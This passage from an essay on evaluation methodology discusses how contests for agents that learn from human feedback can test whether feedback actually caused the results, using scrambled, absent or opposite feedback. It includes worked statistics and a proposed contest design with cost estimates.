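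A run without feedback also can't test premise 3, because an agent that practises for five hours while people compare its clips receives both practice and feedback.

KAIROS did part of this test in 2021 by comparing learned walking with random movement. Goecks and colleagues report ratings for each task, in which learned walking scored 0.9 points higher for caves, 3.4 higher for waterfalls and 2.9 higher for pens, but 2.0 lower for houses. Each difference has a standard deviation of about two points, so the team had too few judgments to tell whether learned walking helped on any one task.

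### Scrambled feedback

To test premise 3, experimenters can scramble the feedback, for example by shuffling the verdicts among the comparisons. The system then gets the same clips, the same number of verdicts and the same amount of training, but the verdicts no longer match the clips.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which the rewards for solving maths problems came from an answer key instead of people. Training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 percentage points, while training it with random rewards raised it by 21.4. The correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points more than random ones did.

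Other families of models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model that did improve had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at most, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

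Replacing the real scores with random numbers can change the distribution of scores as well as which answers score highly. If the real scores for four answers are 1, 1, 1 and 8, random numbers will seldom contain three ties and an outlier. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) therefore describes shuffling the real scores as a closer control than drawing new ones. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used such a control, shuffling the labels in a dataset of moral judgments but keeping the training procedure the same.

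Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, ran both kinds of control with real human preferences. They used questions to which people had written several answers and then voted on them. A language model trained on all the answers, but the experimenters gave the popular ones more weight. If s_i is the standardised score of answer i, and λ sets how strongly votes count, its weight was

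q_i = exp(λ s_i) / Σ exp(λ s_j)

If three answers score 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and λ = 1, their weights are about 72%, 21% and 6%. For the run without preferences, Yuan and colleagues set λ to 0, which gave every answer equal weight. They also did a run with the weights reversed, so that the lowest-scoring answer got the largest weight, and another with the weights shuffled at random among the answers.

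Real weights improved the model's fit to preferences it had not seen, and reversed weights worsened it. Random weights did not improve it, so the gain from real weights came from the content of people's votes. But all three kinds of weights made the model worse at predicting how people write. An experimenter who compared only real weights with equal ones might have wrongly attributed this decline to people's preferences rather than to uneven weighting.

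Scrambled feedback can harm an agent's performance, for example by teaching it to walk in circles. Real feedback would then look more useful than it is, so organisers also need a run without feedback. Demonstrations are awkward to scramble because shuffling the recorded actions would destroy everything in them, including how to walk. Swapping demonstrations between tasks would preserve the general skills and remove only the goal. None of the contests described here has included a scrambled run, so using one in a contest is still a proposal.

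### More feedback and opposite feedback

If feedback caused the score, more feedback should usually raise it, up to a point. In a simple maze, Shin and colleagues' agent performed almost as well with only 15 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, as it did with the true reward itself. In the medium maze, 15 comparisons were not enough.

If the score doesn't rise with more feedback, the feedback may be useless, or the first few comparisons may have been all the agent needed. Organisers can tell which by including a run with no feedback. If the score does rise, the cause may be the extra training that comes with more feedback. To rule this out, organisers could supply 1,000 comparisons in every run and scramble 900 of them, then 500, then none. No contest described here has measured how the score changes with the amount of feedback.

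A sharper test is to have people with opposite preferences train the same system in the same environment. Only the preferences differ, so if the behaviour follows them, the feedback must have made a difference. Shin and colleagues ran this test with a pole hinged to a moving cart. In 1,000 recordings of random movement, the pole swung in each direction for about 72 of every 200 steps. It swung clockwise for 128 steps after training on preferences for clockwise swinging, and counter-clockwise for 190 after training on the opposite preferences. The two tasks are mirror images, so the gap between 128 and 190 suggests that something other than the preferences also had a large effect.

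Li and colleagues' agents would often have failed this test, since many of them behaved well even when their rewards were reversed.

However, an entrant can pass this test with very little learning. A team could write two scripts and use a single human comparison to choose between them. Ten reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scripts. The test also doesn't measure learning about preferences the two groups share. If one group likes small animal pens and the other likes large ones, neither wants a gap in the fence, so an agent gets no credit for having learned from people to close it. Testing with groups that have opposite preferences is also still only a proposal for contests.

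### Tasks revealed after the deadline

Entrants could also submit their training code before the organisers announce the tasks, which might be building a bridge and a watchtower. The organisers would then collect feedback on those tasks and run the code, so a script written for making waterfalls would be useless.

The ARC contests already do something similar with their private puzzles, whose examples resemble demonstrations. But the puzzles share a format, so the 2020 winner could prepare a library of grid operations in advance. None of the contests described here on learning from human feedback has kept its tasks secret, and Rohin Shah rejected the idea for BASALT.

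Hidden tasks rule out scripts that people wrote for a particular task, but a language model inside the entry could still read the task description and write a new script in a few minutes. Organisers could prevent this by withholding the description, so that entries can learn the goal only from feedback. The test would then be less like most real projects, where a designer can say what to build. Hidden tasks also prevent teams from fixing code that crashes on an unfamiliar task, so a low score might reflect a software fault instead of a weak technique.

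### A worked example

Suppose a contest has 100 test cases and three teams. One team submits a script, which passes 60. Another submits an agent that learns everything from feedback, which passes 45. The third combines a script with a part that learns from feedback, and this hybrid passes 70. The organisers then run everything again with scrambled feedback. The hybrid passes 62 and the feedback-only agent passes 5, while the script uses no feedback and doesn't change:

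| Entry | Real feedback | Scrambled feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Script | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Feedback-only agent | 45 | 5 | 40 |

The hybrid has the highest score, followed by the script, but the feedback-only agent has the largest gain and the script has the smallest. Feedback doesn't account for all of the hybrid's 10-point lead over the script, because 2 of those points remain when the feedback is scrambled.

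Even the 8 points are uncertain. If the two hybrid runs used different sets of 100 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −5 to 21, so feedback might have added nothing. The feedback-only agent's gain of 40 has an interval of about 29 to 51, which is clearly above zero.

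Organisers can do better by using the same 100 cases for both runs. If b cases pass only with real feedback and c pass only with scrambled feedback, the standard error in points, for 100 cases, is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / 100)

With b = 10 and c = 2, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval is about 1 to 15. With b = 20 and c = 12, the gain is still 8 points, but the standard error is 5.6 and the interval includes zero again. Organisers therefore need to publish b and c as well as the totals.

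These intervals account only for chance in the test cases, but training also involves chance, so a second run of the same code may produce a better or worse agent. If the score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one real run and one scrambled run has an additional standard error of 4√2, or 5.7 points. With b = 10 and c = 2, this widens the interval to about −5 to 21, which includes zero. Three training runs of each kind would reduce the additional standard error to 3.3 points.

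A large gain doesn't make an entry good, either. The feedback-only agent gained 40 points partly because it started with almost nothing, and the hybrid is the better choice for anyone who just wants the task done. For research, it matters a lot which 45 cases the agent passed. If the script passed all of them too, feedback only replaced some programming, but if the script failed 20 of them, the agent learned from feedback to handle cases that the programmers' script did not. Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend this sort of analysis after any contest, because a single leaderboard number doesn't show where each entry does well.

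### Inflating the gain

If a contest gives prizes for gain, a team can win by making its control run worse. A team that runs its own control can put less effort into it. If the organisers run the control, the team's code can try to detect scrambled feedback and switch off the script. For example, the code could have people compare the same two clips several times, since real judges will usually repeat their answer and scrambled answers will often conflict. If the hybrid switched off its script this way and passed only 20 cases in the control run, its gain would rise from 8 to 50, although the entry had not improved.

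The organisers can prevent this by choosing the control's feedback themselves, running the locked code on their own machines with the same computing time, and not revealing which run is the control. Scrambled feedback could still give the control away, so they should use genuine feedback from people who want something else.

Suppose one group prefers small pens and another prefers large ones. Each group trains its own copy of the entry, and both groups judge both copies. Let M_SL be the pass rate of the copy trained by the small-pen group when the large-pen group judges it, and so on. The gain is

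G = ½ (M_SS + M_LL − M_SL − M_LS)

If an entry's two runs pass 60% and 50% of the time with the group that trained each one, and 30% and 20% of the time with the other group, G is 30 points. A script that does not use feedback builds the same pen in both runs, so its G is zero apart from chance. Each run is the real run for the group that trained it and the control for the other group, so a team that weakens the control also lowers its own score.

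### Do only results matter?

Someone might extend Shah and colleagues' case for open rules and object that only results matter, since real designers may use any method. On this view, if a script makes better waterfalls, the designer should use it, and measuring what feedback contributed is a distraction.

This is a good argument against banning scripts, but a control run still lets teams use any method and lets the main prize go to the best score. The objection is also right about a designer who has exactly the task in the contest. But BASALT's organisers chose the waterfall task to represent tasks, such as a virtual assistant's, where nobody can write down the right behaviour for every situation. A result on waterfalls applies to those tasks only if whatever caused it would work there too, and a script for making waterfalls would not.

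A contest judged on results shows which entered system the judges liked best on the contest's tasks, within its limits on time and computing. If a script wins, the contest also shows that entrants didn't need the intended technique to reach that score. It doesn't show how much each part of the winning system contributed. If the technique lost, the researcher won't know whether it was weak or whether entrants just put less work into it.

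### A possible contest design

The following design combines several of these tests. It is a proposal, and would add a second round to an open contest like BASALT:

1. Before the contest, the organisers run a simple script and an agent without feedback on each candidate task. They drop tasks on which either does nearly as well as people.
2. In the open round, teams may use any method. Judges rank the entries, and the main prizes go to the highest scores. All teams lock their training code.
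3. Five teams enter the second round: the top three, and two whose use of feedback the organisers' advisers find most promising. Without those two places, the round might contain nothing but scripts.
4. The organisers reveal two new building tasks, each with two opposite preferences. They assign people to each preference, and those people give every run five hours of feedback. The code receives no written description of the goal.
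5. Each team's code trains twice for each preference, from different random starting points, and twice on each task without feedback.
6. Every resulting agent makes 25 attempts, and a judge from each side decides whether each attempt succeeded. A separate prize goes to the team with the highest G, provided its agents also beat the organisers' own agent without feedback.

There would be 40 training runs with feedback and 20 without. The resulting 60 agents would make 1,500 attempts, which require 3,000 verdicts. If a verdict takes five minutes, the human work comes to about 500 hours:

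| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback | 40 runs × 5 hours | 200 |
| Judging | 3,000 verdicts × 5 minutes | 250 |
| Briefing people and checking their work | Allowance | 50 |

At $20 an hour this would cost $10,000, less than the judging alone cost in 2022. Shah and colleagues suggested a limit of five hours of feedback per task in their draft rules. Much of the necessary system has been built before, since Milani and colleagues arranged for contractors to connect to the training runs and give feedback. With one day of training per task, as in BASALT, the 60 runs would take 60 days on one machine or six days on ten.

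The design could detect a gain of 30 points, but probably not one as small as the hybrid's 8 points. Each team's G would come from 200 attempts, so its standard error would be up to 7 points, not counting differences between training runs. Halving that error would take four times as many attempts and about 750 more hours of judging.

The tasks would also have to be easier than BASALT's, where even the 2022 winner seldom built a satisfactory pen. If every agent fails, every G will be close to zero. Even on easier tasks, G doesn't measure how much the agent learned from people about what both groups want, such as a pen without gaps. The runs without feedback would give some idea of this, but a team could weaken those runs, so no prize depends on them.

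People who have been told to prefer small pens may also give more consistent feedback than people with real and partly unconscious tastes. And a team could guess that size will matter, write a script with an adjustable size, and use a few comparisons to set it. That entry would deserve some credit for learning from human feedback, but it would have learned only what its programmers had made adjustable. The organisers would therefore have to choose preferences that programmers are unlikely to anticipate.
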